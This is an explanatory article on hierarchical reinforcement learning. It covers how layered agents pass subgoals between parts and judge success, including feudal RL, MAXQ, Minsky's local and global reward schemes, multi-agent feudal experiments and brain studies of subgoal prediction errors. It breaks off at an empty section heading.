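# How the Parts of a Layered Agent Tell Each Other Goals and Judge Their Own Success

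## Layered agents and why every part needs a test of success

A layered agent, or hierarchical agent, is an artificial system that acts in an environment and has levels of parts, with higher parts setting goals for lower ones. Many robots have this structure, with a slow planner above a fast motor controller. So do systems of language models in which one model hands pieces of a job to others. Engineers add the layers because long tasks are hard to learn in one piece. The Stanford CS 224R lecture *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with baking a cheesecake. Contracting a thigh muscle is easy, baking the cake is very hard, and taking a step, walking to the door, going to the store and buying the ingredients fall in between.

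An undivided agent can work with one goal and one measure of success. In a layered agent, the parts must pass goals to each other, and something in the system must determine whether the responsible part achieved each goal.

The Thousand Brains Project's *Decompose Goals into Subgoals & Communicate* illustrates the problem with a robot that lays a table. The page is part of the documentation of a research group that models its AI system on the columns of the brain's neocortex. In the example, a module that models dinner tables receives the goal of a fully laid table. It can look around the scene and infer whether the table matches its model, but it cannot move anything. When it detects a misplaced fork, it sends a module that models forks the goal of having the fork in a certain position relative to the robot's body. The fork module holds information about the fork's shape, and it sends further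 goals to the motor system or to a module that controls a hand. None of these modules could do the job alone. This is a plan for later work, and the group has not settled how a goal for the fork becomes pressure on the fork. In a simpler version with two parts, a planner sends the goal of having the fork left of the plate, and an arm controller moves it there.

### Rewards, policies, managers and workers

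Most of the vocabulary for such systems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the fork, plate and arm. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, such as sending a command to a motor. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. After acting, the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that is higher when things go better. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward.

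That total usually gives less weight to rewards that come late. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory essay, writes it as

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose the arm controller issues 50 commands a second and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A reward that arrives ten seconds after a command then counts for less than 1% of its face value when the agent works out what that command was worth.

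If the robot finishes the table and receives a reward of 0, the number also doesn't show which command, by which part, was wrong. *Credit assignment* means finding out which part or action deserves reward or blame for a result. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the problem in 1961. In a layered agent it has two sides, because the fault may lie at any moment of the run and in any of the parts.

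Layers can make it easier to trace a reward back to the decisions that led to it. According to The Gradient, an agent without layers treats a task as one long path of tiny steps, and information about the reward has to travel back along the whole path. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, compares a layered agent to a researcher whose experiment went wrong and who reviews a handful of decisions, such as the choice of evaluation metric, before looking at individual keystrokes. Dividing a task into segments also makes it easier to tell whether any one segment is complete, which narrows the search for a small mistake inside it.

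A *manager* is a part that sets subgoals for the parts below it, and a *worker* is a part that tries to achieve a subgoal it received. One part can be both. The fork module, for example, is a worker for the table module and a manager for the hand. Stanford CS 224R describes the exchange as a loop. The high-level policy takes in the current observation and the overall task and outputs a goal. The low-level policy takes in the observation and that goal and outputs one action after another until a new goal arrives. Researchers call the low-level policy *goal-conditioned* because the current goal is one of its inputs. The same arm controller can therefore place a fork or a knife, depending on the goal it receives.

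If engineers connect the two policies, let them develop any internal code for goals, and train both at once on the final result, the result is a flat policy, according to the lecture. This is one large policy with no real division of labour. To get a worker, engineers have to train the lower policy on the subgoal itself and leave the original task to the upper one, which requires a measure of success for the subgoal. The lecture leaves open whether the division always helps, and reports no conclusive comparison yet between two separate policies and a single one that writes out its intermediate goals before acting.

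### Why one reward for the whole is a poor teacher

If every part gets the same reward, based on whether the whole table came out right, a part can do its own job and still go unrewarded. Suppose the robot has ten parts, one for the fork, one for the knife and so on, and the table counts as laid only if all ten succeed. If each part succeeds independently with probability 0.8, the whole succeeds with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, or about 11% of the time.

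Even when a part places its fork correctly, the table is wrong unless the other nine parts also succeed, which has a probability of $0.8^9 \approx 0.134$. So a part that succeeds still receives the signal "failure" about 87% of the time.

The signal also provides little information about which parts failed. Before a run, the fork part has a 20% chance of failing. After a failed run, the chance that it failed is $0.2/0.893$, about 22%. On an average failed run, nearly eight of the ten parts did what they should, but the reward counts against all ten.

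Learning remains possible, since the table sometimes comes out right when the fork part succeeds and never when it fails. With enough runs the difference will show. But the robot needs about nine runs on average to produce one correct table with ten parts, about 87 with twenty, and about 70,000 with fifty. (Failures that tend to occur together, say because one knocked glass spoils several places at once, would make these numbers less extreme.)

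An all-or-nothing reward is the harshest case, and one might hope that partial credit would solve the problem. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved in 2005 that in general it does not. In their worst case each of $n$ agents chooses between two actions, of which one earns 1 and the other 0, and the learning program receives only the average over all agents. That average can take just $n+1$ values. After $m$ trials the program has therefore received one of at most $(n+1)^m$ sequences of numbers, and it can arrive at no more than that many policies. But there are $2^n$ ways in which the right actions could be distributed over the agents. To be sure of a near-optimal policy whichever of them is the true one, the program needs at least

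$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

trials, which is roughly proportional to the number of agents. Bagnell and Ng apply this to a region with 100,000 traffic lights, where one trial takes a day. The formula gives about 2,800 days. They themselves, leaving out the logarithm, speak of something on the order of 100,000.

If the program receives each agent's own reward, the number of trials it needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$, because all the agents can learn from the same trial, each from its own reward. A larger group needs more trials only because it is more likely to contain some agent whose data are misleading by chance. In one experiment, the agents looked after a ring of computers that crashed at random, more often when a neighbour was down. A program that used only rewards from each machine's neighbourhood needed about the same number of examples at every ring size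 tested, up to more than 100 machines.

The proof for local rewards holds only if each agent influences just a few neighbours, the program has a map of who influences whom, exploration reaches every local situation often enough, and the reward for the whole is the sum of the local rewards. Laying a table fails the last condition, because a perfectly placed fork is worth little if the plate is put on top of it. The result is still a strong reason to measure each part separately, but it does not guarantee that parts which do well by their own measures will add up to a good whole.

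### Subgoal, success test, verdict and report

To measure each part separately, the system needs more than a reward. The *subgoal* is the result the manager asks for, such as a fork to the left of the plate. The *success test* is the rule or model that decides whether the worker met the subgoal. For the fork, it might require a gap of two to four centimetres from the plate's rim, with the handle towards the diner. The *verdict* is the test's output for one attempt, either a yes-or-no answer or a score. The *report* is anything else the worker sends back, for example that a napkin was in the way and is now on the chair.

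People easily confuse a subgoal with the test of whether it was met, because in ordinary speech "put the fork left of the plate" seems to contain its own test. That test is loose, since a fork one metre to the left satisfies the words. The planner may have a precise test and send a vague subgoal, or the test may belong to a separate model, a judge, that neither sets subgoals nor controls the arm. People also easily mistake a report for a verdict. If the arm controller sends "fork placed" at the end of every movement, whatever happened to the fork, it is reporting success without testing for it.

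Some older designs define the parts of a skill separately. In the options framework, which The Gradient calls the best-known formulation of hierarchical reinforcement learning, a skill has three components: the set of states in which it may start, a policy, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. MAXQ, a method for dividing a task into a tree of subtasks, defines each subtask by a rule for when it ends, a set of actions and its own "pseudo reward". This separates the rule for ending from the reward for ending well. A subtask of placing a fork can end with the fork in place or on the floor, and only the first outcome should earn a reward.

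### Receiving a reward and judging it

A worker can learn from a reward without access to the test that produced it. Suppose the planner looks at the table after each movement and sends the arm controller a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The controller needs only a learning rule that makes the commands that led to a 1 more likely. Even the subgoal could be an arbitrary code. If the controller is always rewarded for putting the fork left of the plate when it receives "17", it can learn to do so without representing what 17 stands for. Feudal reinforcement learning, an early scheme of managers and workers, depends on rewards from above in this way. Reinforcement learning in general treats the reward calculation as outside the learner, since a learner that could rewrite the calculation would no longer have a fixed task.

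Judging its own reward asks more of the worker. It must hold the test itself, as a function that takes the present state $s$ and the subgoal $g$ and returns a verdict:

$$\text{test}(s, g) \in \{0, 1\}$$

To judge whether it has succeeded, the worker must receive the subgoal in a form it can compare with its own sensor readings, such as a target position for the fork. The bare code 17 is enough only if the worker already has a stored test for it.

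Many workers can operate without such a test, but stopping is often a problem for them. Stanford CS 224R gives two ways to decide when to move on to the next subgoal. The agent can wait until the worker has completed the current one, which is ideal in principle but depends on an estimate of completion that is hard to get right. If the estimate never reaches "done", the arm keeps adjusting a fork that is already in place and never moves on to the knife. According to the lecture, such an agent easily gets stuck permanently. Alternatively, the manager can issue a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, which is simpler and doesn't require the worker to judge anything. However, a short interval leaves more of the work to the manager, while a long one may let the worker spend the whole interval on a wrong subgoal or sit idle after finishing.

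A controller with its own test can also retry. When the fork slips from the gripper, it can register the failure and pick the fork up again, whereas a controller without a test has to wait for the planner to evaluate the attempt. The test matters even more in practice sessions. If an arm makes a thousand placements overnight with the planner switched off, it can't learn whether any of them succeeded unless the controller can score them.

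Sometimes the manager cannot see the result. The planner's camera may show the fork in the right place while the arm still blocks the plate's edge, and it will hardly show whether the grip was firm, which pressure sensors in the fingers register at once. Many designs restrict the manager's view on purpose. In the feudal scheme, as The Gradient describes it, a manager needs the state only at the level of detail of its own choices and has no information about how the worker carried out the order. This keeps the manager's problem small, but any part of success that depends on finer detail has to be judged lower down, or by another part that can read the same sensors.

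A worker's own test can be wrong, and a manager that relies on it inherits the error. But wherever the test is located, it has to fit a subgoal that another part set. Does this mean the parts need a common language?

The Thousand Brains Project's *Cortical Messaging Protocol* specifies a common format for messages between all the modules in its system. A message contains features at a pose, meaning a location and a rotation in space, together with the sender's identity and a confidence rating. Locations are given in a common frame, such as the robot's body, so a given location refers to the same place for every module. Goals use the same format. Under the names announced in the project's *State -> Message, GoalState -> Goal*, a goal is one kind of message in the software, alongside percepts and votes. One aim, according to the project's *Long-Term Goals and Principles*, is for outside developers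 to be able to build very different kinds of modules that still work together.

The modules share little, however. They never send each other their internal models, so the hand can receive a target pose without any of what the fork module has stored about forks. The controller that learned what to do on receiving 17 shared even less with its planner, only a code and a number. How much the parts of a layered agent must share probably depends on which of them have to judge success as well as receive rewards for it, and on whether they can learn a shared code or need one from the start.

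## Rewarding a part for obeying its order or for the success of the whole

A worker can meet its subgoal while the larger task fails, so the designers of a layered agent must decide what reward the worker gets when that happens. Minsky illustrates the problem in *Local Responsibility*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Alice owns a wholesale store and asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells the salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles brings in a large order on good terms, but radios are in short supply and the firm can't deliver them. Alice has good reason to punish Bill, whose job was to check the stock, but should Charles be rewarded?

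Under Minsky's local scheme, an agent (his word for any small part of a mind) earns a reward whenever it helps accomplish its supervisor's goal, so Bill rewards Charles. Under his global scheme, an agent earns a reward only when it helps accomplish a top-level goal, so Charles gets nothing.

Local reward is easy to build because each manager only has to compare a result with its own order. Global reward requires machinery to trace which agents are connected to the original goal by an unbroken chain of accomplished subgoals. This is more selective than giving every part of the table-laying robot the same signal, because after a success only the parts that contributed would get a reward. After a failure, though, no part gets a reward, however well most of them did. Minsky concludes that under the global scheme agents learn more slowly and often learn nothing from an experience.

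He still thinks the global scheme is right when mistakes are very dangerous or when there is plenty of time, because Charles could eventually learn to check the stock himself. Suppose, for example, that the radios are missing for four orders in ten. If Charles never checks, he earns a reward for every order under the local scheme and for six in ten under the global one. If he checks first and offers customers something the firm has, he loses one order in ten, but the firm can deliver all the others. He then earns a reward nine times in ten under either scheme, so he learns to check only under the global one.

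The local scheme lets many agents improve at once, each at its own job, whatever the others are doing. Minsky suspects that a mind has several such schemes available and that some of its parts learn when to use each.

An earlier failure explains part of Minsky's caution. The Snarc, a learning machine he designed, had forty agents connected more or less at random, and after each success a reward system made every agent more likely to activate the same neighbours again. Minsky recalls in *Reinforcement and Reward*, the preceding section of the book, that the machine learned to solve easy problems quickly but never learned to solve hard ones. In a complicated maze, the same agent might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at the next. The reward strengthened both suggestions, so they tended to cancel out. Rewarding only the last few moves before a success would have avoided some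 of this, but then the machine could have learned to solve only problems with short solutions.

So a reward has to be tied to the particular job an agent was doing. In Minsky's example of a child building a tower of blocks, pushing one block aside can help by making room for another. But a builder who concludes from this that pushing is useful in general will never finish another tower.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

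In 1992, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* turned the local scheme into a working program modelled on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the managers directly below it and has full control over their rewards and punishments, but must satisfy the manager above it. Only the lowest level acts in the world.

Two principles govern the exchange. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards a worker for carrying out its order, whether or not the result helps the manager with its own task. Charles gets his reward, but a salesman who ignored the order for radios and sold a warehouse full of lamps would get none, even if the lamps turned a bad year for Alice into a good one. The low levels can therefore become competent early, before the agent has ever reached the top-level goal, when they would have learned nothing from a global reward.

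*Information hiding* restricts the worker's view as well as the manager's. A worker cannot see the order its manager received. Charles, for example, has been told to sell radios but doesn't know Alice's sales target. The manager does need to know what conditions fulfill the order it gives, and it needs some measure of what it took to fulfill it.

Dayan and Hinton tried this on a maze in which the agent has to find a goal whose position it doesn't know at first. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on down to single squares, with a manager for each area at each level. A manager at a middle level has five commands. North, south, east and west tell the level below to move to the neighbouring area in that direction, and the fifth, written as a star, tells it to search for the goal inside the current area. The top level can only order a search because its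 area is the whole maze. Single squares can't be divided further, so the bottom level can only move.

The learning method is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it shifts the entry a little towards what it has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

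Here $s'$ is the state the agent reached, $r$ the reward on the way, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\alpha$ the size of the adjustment. A flat Q-learner has one such table for the whole maze. In the feudal system, every manager has a table based on path lengths. Each table is also indexed by the command $c$ from above, so it stores $Q(s,c,a)$. Because the command is part of the worker's state, the worker's policy is goal-conditioned.

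Suppose the agent is in the north-east quarter and the order for that quarter is "south". For each command it could give, the quarter's manager looks up the estimated length of the path to the areas just below the quarter's southern edge, then picks a command and passes it down. Each manager below does the same at a finer scale, until the lowest level moves the agent by one square. A higher manager regains control only when the agent crosses from one of that manager's areas into another.

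At that point the manager can update its table, but only if every level below obeyed its order. Early in training, a worker ordered to go "south" may leave through the eastern side instead. If the manager counted that as the result of ordering "south", its table would reflect the worker's mistake rather than the value of going south.

At first, "south" is as arbitrary as the arm controller's code 17. Dayan and Hinton say that its meaning for a worker is the way it comes to influence the worker's choices. For it to gain that meaning, the manager only has to reward the same transitions consistently.

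On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was slower than flat Q-learning at first. Many low-level moves were wasted because they didn't carry out the orders from above, and the managers had to learn not to order impossible moves or searches in the wrong places. Later it learned much faster, because once a high-level manager has learned which distant part of the maze contains the goal, it can send the agent there directly, without searching everything on the way in detail. When the goal was then moved, the system was again slower at first, because it kept searching the old place, and then faster, because the lower levels could still get around the maze. Tests on other sizes suggested that the advantage arrives sooner in more complex mazes. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters, so the learning curves are weak evidence of the advantage's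 size.

Dayan and Hinton also acknowledge the design's limits. It needs a sensible division of the space, and even in their own maze the division led to some poor moves, such as going north from a square where south was better. Each worker has to learn every order its manager might give, including useless ones, which is wasteful unless the task changes often. A worker that knew its manager's own orders could sometimes take a short cut past the manager, but if every worker had all that information, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze. Their main worry is that the upper levels have only a coarse view of the space. What happens next may depend on details missing from that view, and the problem can then become insoluble for those levels.

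They mention a rival result that suggests local reward isn't always necessary. Jameson, working independently in 1992, trained a two-level controller to balance a pole upright. In one version, the lower part was rewarded for following the upper part's commands. In the other, both parts received the same reward from the world, and the lower part's predictions of future reward also had to depend significantly on the upper part's output. Both versions balanced the pole for long periods. A shared reward can evidently be good enough when there are two parts and the task gives constant feedback, as long as something stops the lower part from ignoring its orders.

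Each level of a feudal system learns while the others are still changing, so it was unclear for a long time whether the levels would ever converge. Dietterich objected in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) that the feudal method does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. But Carvalho, Melo and Santos later proved that every level reaches the correct solution with probability 1, a result Diogo Carvalho summarises in AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024). As a worker's skill converges, the environment its manager experiences converges too, and Q-learning still works in an environment that changes in this way. "Correct" presumably means correct for the problem each level faces, so the system could still fail in a different way.

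### The worker that takes the nearest door

A robot has to get from one room to a goal in another. Two doors connect the rooms, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the goal. The far door is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. The total penalty is therefore 15 through the near door and 9 through the far one.

Suppose a manager gives a worker the subgoal "leave the room". In MAXQ, a worker learns from the ordinary reward, here a penalty for each step, plus the subtask's *pseudo-reward*, which depends on the state in which the subtask ends. If the pseudo-reward is 0 at both doors, the worker takes the near door, which is 3 steps away, rather than the far one, which is 5. It has obeyed its order in the fewest steps, but the whole trip takes 6 steps more than necessary.

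The far door saves 8 steps later, so it is better for the whole trip whenever it is less than 8 steps further away than the near door. The worker therefore chooses the wrong door from every starting square where the far door is 1 to 7 steps further away.

Dietterich used a maze of this kind to distinguish two standards of success. A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask does as well as it can by its own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. Taking the near door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. A worker that always used the far door would fit the same hierarchy, so the division into rooms does not cause the problem.

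The robot can get stuck in a loop, which is worse than a detour. Dietterich considers a case where the robot can also move back west and the designer ends the second room's subtask when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, much like the rule for the first room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the worker learns to leave. The robot then moves back and forth between the rooms forever, with each worker succeeding every time. In another maze, a worker told to leave a hallway would have learned to take one step back into the junction it came from, because that was the easiest way out. Dietterich prevented this by requiring it to come out at a different junction.

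One remedy is to give the worker a pseudo-reward at each door equal to the reward for the rest of the trip. With −12 at the near door and −4 at the far one, the worker compares totals of −15 and −9 and correctly chooses the far door. But the designer would have to know these values in advance. Dean and Lin showed in 1995 how a program can start with guesses, solve the whole problem, correct the guesses from the solution and repeat. They proved that this reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the problem repeatedly may take as long as learning without layers. Parr's 1998 method prepares several sets of door values for each subtask and can come arbitrarily close to the best policy, but it has to solve a series of optimisation problems that grow with the number of states in the subtask.

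The manager could also give a more precise order. Dietterich suggests defining a few versions of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards, such as "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door", and letting the program learn which to call. This adds little work when there are only a few doors. Alternatively, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that MAXQ lets a programmer give the worker selected context by adding the relevant features of the state as parameters of the subtask. If the worker receives the location of the goal along with the order to leave, it can choose the right door for that goal, but it has to learn the subtask separately for each location.

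The main drawback of most of these remedies is that the worker's policy becomes harder to reuse and depends on more information. A worker with no information about the goal can use one policy for leaving the room on every trip, and it needs to represent only its own position. If rewards from the rest of the trip influence how it leaves the room, it has to distinguish all the situations in which those rewards differ, and in general it needs the state of the entire problem. Dietterich's main example of reuse is a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives him somewhere else. Driving to a given place is the same job whether the passenger is waiting there or already in the car, so the taxi can learn it once and use it for both halves of the task.

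Dietterich sketches a compromise in which the program adjusts the door values while it learns. A worker that ignores the goal's location can then learn only an average value for each door. If the goal changes sides from trip to trip, each door might be 4 steps from it half the time and 12 steps the other half. Both doors then get a value of −8, so the worker again takes the door nearest to its own position.

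Dietterich prefers to keep workers ignorant of their context and to relax this where necessary, and his experiments give some reason for it. On a 100-location navigation task by Leslie Kaelbling, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning when its subtasks could ignore irrelevant parts of the state, but much more slowly when they couldn't. MAXQ's final policy was slightly worse. Even when Dietterich let the program reconsider its subtask after every move, it took about one step more on average to reach the goal than flat Q-learning did. That difference seems acceptable on a small grid, but he concedes that recursively optimal policies can be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones.

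### One manager with several workers

Dayan and Hinton's managers each had one worker active at a time. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) extended the idea to several workers acting at once. Only the manager receives the reward for the task. It sends each worker a message, and a fixed rule turns the message into the worker's reward function.

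Their main test takes place on a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. A "speaker" can see which landmark is the target but can't move. A "listener" can move and see the landmarks but can't see which one is the target. The task reward is higher the closer the listener is to the target. In the feudal version, the speaker is the manager and its messages are orders to approach particular landmarks. The listener earns its reward for approaching the landmark named in the order, even if that landmark isn't the target.

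Ahilan and Dayan compared this with two methods in which every agent learns from the shared task reward. In DDPG, each agent trains on its own observations. MADDPG also gives each agent a network, used only during training, that estimates future reward from the observations and actions of all agents. The feudal agents also used DDPG, but with changed rewards. Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 25 steps. The table gives the mean reward per episode at the end of training, and numbers closer to zero are better. The last column is for an agent that moves to the middle of all the landmarks.

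| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG | Move to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With one listener and three landmarks, the shared reward did not hurt MADDPG, which also converged in fewer than half as many episodes as the feudal agents. Local reward becomes an advantage as the task grows. With ten listeners, both shared-reward methods did worse than a policy of going to the middle and ignoring the messages. This fits the earlier calculation for a table with many parts, where a shared signal carries less information about each part as the number of parts grows.

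The sequence in which the agents learned also fits the feudal argument. The listener became good at following orders while the speaker was still giving wrong ones. The listener's behaviour was then predictable enough for the speaker to learn which order led to which result, and the speaker went on to name the right landmark every time.

The feudal agents differed from the other groups in more than local reward. They had a ready-made code, since each message already stood for a landmark, while the speakers and listeners in the other groups had to develop one. Ahilan and Dayan limit their claim to cases with an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. Their manager also kept each order in force for eight steps. When it could change the order at every step, the feudal system did about as well as MADDPG. Even one repetition improved the feudal system greatly, but repeating messages didn't help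 MADDPG. Ahilan and Dayan also trained the workers alone for the first 10,000 episodes, which helped, though the feudal system beat the other two on the 12-landmark task without it. So much of the result may come from stable orders in a fixed vocabulary, which local reward makes it possible to use.

In a second task, three workers had to cover three target landmarks without bumping into each other, while avoiding three decoys that only the speaker could tell apart from the targets. After 150,000 episodes, the feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as the MADDPG team. Agents trained with the other two methods collided more than four times as often as the feudal team. Collision penalties went straight to the workers and not to the manager, so reward hiding was incomplete. This mixture is also sensible for a team like Charles and Bill's, because a manager can reward a worker for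 obeying its order while the worker is still penalized directly for harm it is best placed to avoid.

When one of the three workers was faster than the others, the manager learned to send it to the farthest target, and did so in every test episode with one distant target and two near ones.

The comparison, from 2019, used small simulated worlds. By then, some feudal designs had moved away from strict reward hiding. FeUdal Networks, a 2017 design with learned goals, does not isolate its worker from the task reward the way Dayan and Hinton did. Ahilan and Dayan left open how agents might learn and agree on a language for setting goals, which they considered a very important problem.

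### Prediction errors for subgoals in the brain

If people also learn in layers, their brains might contain a reward signal for subgoals, separate from the signal for the whole task. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the *prediction error*, the difference between how well things are going and how well it expected them to go. Earlier work had linked prediction errors about ordinary rewards to several brain structures. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues looked for prediction errors about a subgoal that brings no reward of its own in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2011).

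Volunteers played a video game in which they steered a truck to a package and then to a house. Delivering the package was the goal, and picking it up was the subgoal. On some trips the package suddenly jumped to another point on an ellipse with the truck and the house at its foci. This kept the whole trip the same length, even when the package landed further from the truck. In that case a layered learner should register a bad surprise at the level of the subgoal, while an undivided learner should register no error.

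In their model, a subgoal that lies $d$ steps away has the value $\gamma^{d}$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the distance is $d$ before a move and $d'$ after it, the error is

$$\delta = \gamma^{\,1+d'} - \gamma^{\,d}$$

Suppose the package is 4 steps away. After a normal step it is 3 steps away, and the error is $0.9^4 - 0.9^4 = 0$. If the package jumps during that step and ends up 6 steps away, the error is $0.9^7 - 0.9^4$, about −0.18. The same formula applied to the distance to the house still gives 0.

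In the first experiment, nine people played while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Compared with jumps that left the package's distance from the truck unchanged, jumps that moved it further away produced a negative wave near the top of the head. The wave resembled one that researchers had found after ordinary disappointments about reward, but it peaked later. In the second experiment, 30 people played in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Activity rose with the size of the predicted error in the anterior insula and in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain. Fourteen others played a version in which the package jumped closer. Activity in the right nucleus accumbens, a structure often active after unexpected rewards, rose with the size of the good surprise, but activity in the left one did not.

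If people simply enjoyed picking up packages, the package would be an ordinary reward, and even an undivided learner would register an error when it moved away. To test this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues gave 22 people a choice between two packages, similar to the robot's choice between two doors. One package could be nearer to the truck while the other made for a shorter trip overall. People chose by the length of the whole trip, and the distance to the package had no measurable influence, even when the two trips were almost equally long.

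People in this game didn't make the worker's mistake, although their brains responded to setbacks on the way to the subgoal. A layered learner should behave in roughly the same way if its upper level picks the subgoal by global reward and a local signal only guides the work towards it.

The evidence is limited in some respects. The groups were small, and some effects appeared on only one side of the brain. The players already knew how to play, so the experiments show a response to the jump but not that anyone learned from it. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues found reasons to doubt that shifts of attention explain the results, but they don't rule out a role for attention.

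They also did not establish which chemical signal was involved. Many researchers think that dopamine carries ordinary prediction errors. If dopamine carried errors about both the package and the delivery, the brain would need some way to tell them apart, or it would credit the wrong level. Scanner images can't show whether it does. *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* notes that blood-oxygen measurements do not reveal the action of any particular neurotransmitter.

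A second group, Diuk and colleagues, found support in 2013 by scanning people as they played a gambling-style task with two levels. The review *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* counts both studies as support for prediction errors at the level of the goal and of the subgoal. Such work is still uncommon. According to *The contribution of striatal pseudo-reward prediction errors to value-based decision-making*, most studies of how the brain learns have used simple associations between a stimulus and a response.

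Later findings suggest the separation is less clear. In another version of the delivery game, the medial prefrontal cortex responded to good surprises about the subgoal, but when an event changed the prospects for both the subgoal and the goal, its response reflected only the goal. Researchers recording from single neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) have found some that code errors about subgoals, though far fewer than code the main goal. The region may also have a different function, which is to track progress through a task. *ACC representations of reward-driven motivation over hierarchically-organized behavior* describes an experiment in which people carried out the steps of making coffee or tea. Activity patterns in the ACC carried information about which sequence a person was performing and how far along it was. Such a signal could exist without any local reward.

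## Subgoals given as states to reach

In the truck game, the subgoal was a place to reach. A manager can send such a subgoal as a list of numbers in the same format as the worker's sensor readings, for example two coordinates on the table and an angle for the fork. Unlike the feudal command "south", this message has a meaning from the start. Comparing it with the fork's current position gives a reward for any subgoal, so nobody has to write a separate test for each one.

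Most of the methods below date from 2017 to 2019, and their scores are now history. Their reward formulas are still in use.

### Three rewards from one distance

Let $D(t)$ be the distance between the state at time $t$ and the subgoal, and let $\epsilon$ be the threshold below which the subgoal counts as met. For the step from $t$ to $t+1$, designers usually choose one of three rewards:

$$r_{\text{threshold}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D(t+1) < \epsilon \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

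$$r_{\text{distance}} = -D(t+1)$$

$$r_{\text{progress}} = D(t) - D(t+1)$$

*MGHRL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) uses the threshold reward for a simulated robot gripper. HIRO, a two-level method introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018), uses the negative distance. *HRL4IN* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2019) rewards progress for a robot that must open a door on its way to another room.

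Suppose the fork is 30 cm from its place, the arm moves it to 12 cm and then to 1 cm, and the threshold is 2 cm.

| Move | Threshold | Negative distance | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm to 12 cm | −1 | −12 | 18 |
| 12 cm to 1 cm | 0 | −1 | 11 |
| Total | −1 | −13 | 29 |

The threshold reward is the result of the success test (1 or 0) minus 1. A fork that stops at 3 cm gets the same −1 as a fork that never moves, so a worker that is starting to learn gets almost no guidance. The other two rewards score every move but don't show whether the worker has reached the subgoal. HRL4IN therefore uses a separate threshold to decide when the worker is done, while HIRO uses no threshold and replaces the subgoal after a fixed number of steps.

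Rewards for progress add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever happens in between. If the fork slipped back from 12 cm to 20 cm before reaching 1 cm, the total would still be 18 − 8 + 19 = 29. With negative distance as the reward, the total would fall from −13 to −33. A worker rewarded for progress has a reason to hurry only if later rewards count for less.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues gives some idea of how much the grading matters. They trained PEARL, a method without layers that adapts quickly to new versions of a task. With graded rewards, it succeeded in 61% of tests at pushing a box and 98% at picking one up and placing it. With a threshold reward, the figures were 15% and 47% when training included a technique called hindsight experience replay, and PEARL solved none of the tasks without it.

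The trick is to change the goal after the attempt. If the arm leaves the fork 12 cm from its place, the program stores a copy of the attempt with that spot as the goal. The copy counts as a success, so a goal-conditioned policy can learn from it how to reach that spot. Fu and colleagues' own two-level system combined this trick with threshold rewards and reached 76% at pushing and 92% at picking and placing. So a threshold reward can be enough, but the learner needs help finding its first successes.

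All three rewards also depend on how the designer measures distance. If the list mixes centimetres and degrees, a fork that is 3 cm from its place and turned by 40 degrees has a distance of $\sqrt{3^2 + 40^2} \approx 40.1$, nearly all of it from the angle. HIRO weights all position readings of the robot's body equally. In HRL4IN, the manager sends each subgoal with a mask that selects the readings that count. While the robot reaches for the door handle, for instance, the manager can make the reward depend on the hand alone. The manager also decides whether the worker may use the wheels, the arm or both.

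### Directions in a learned space

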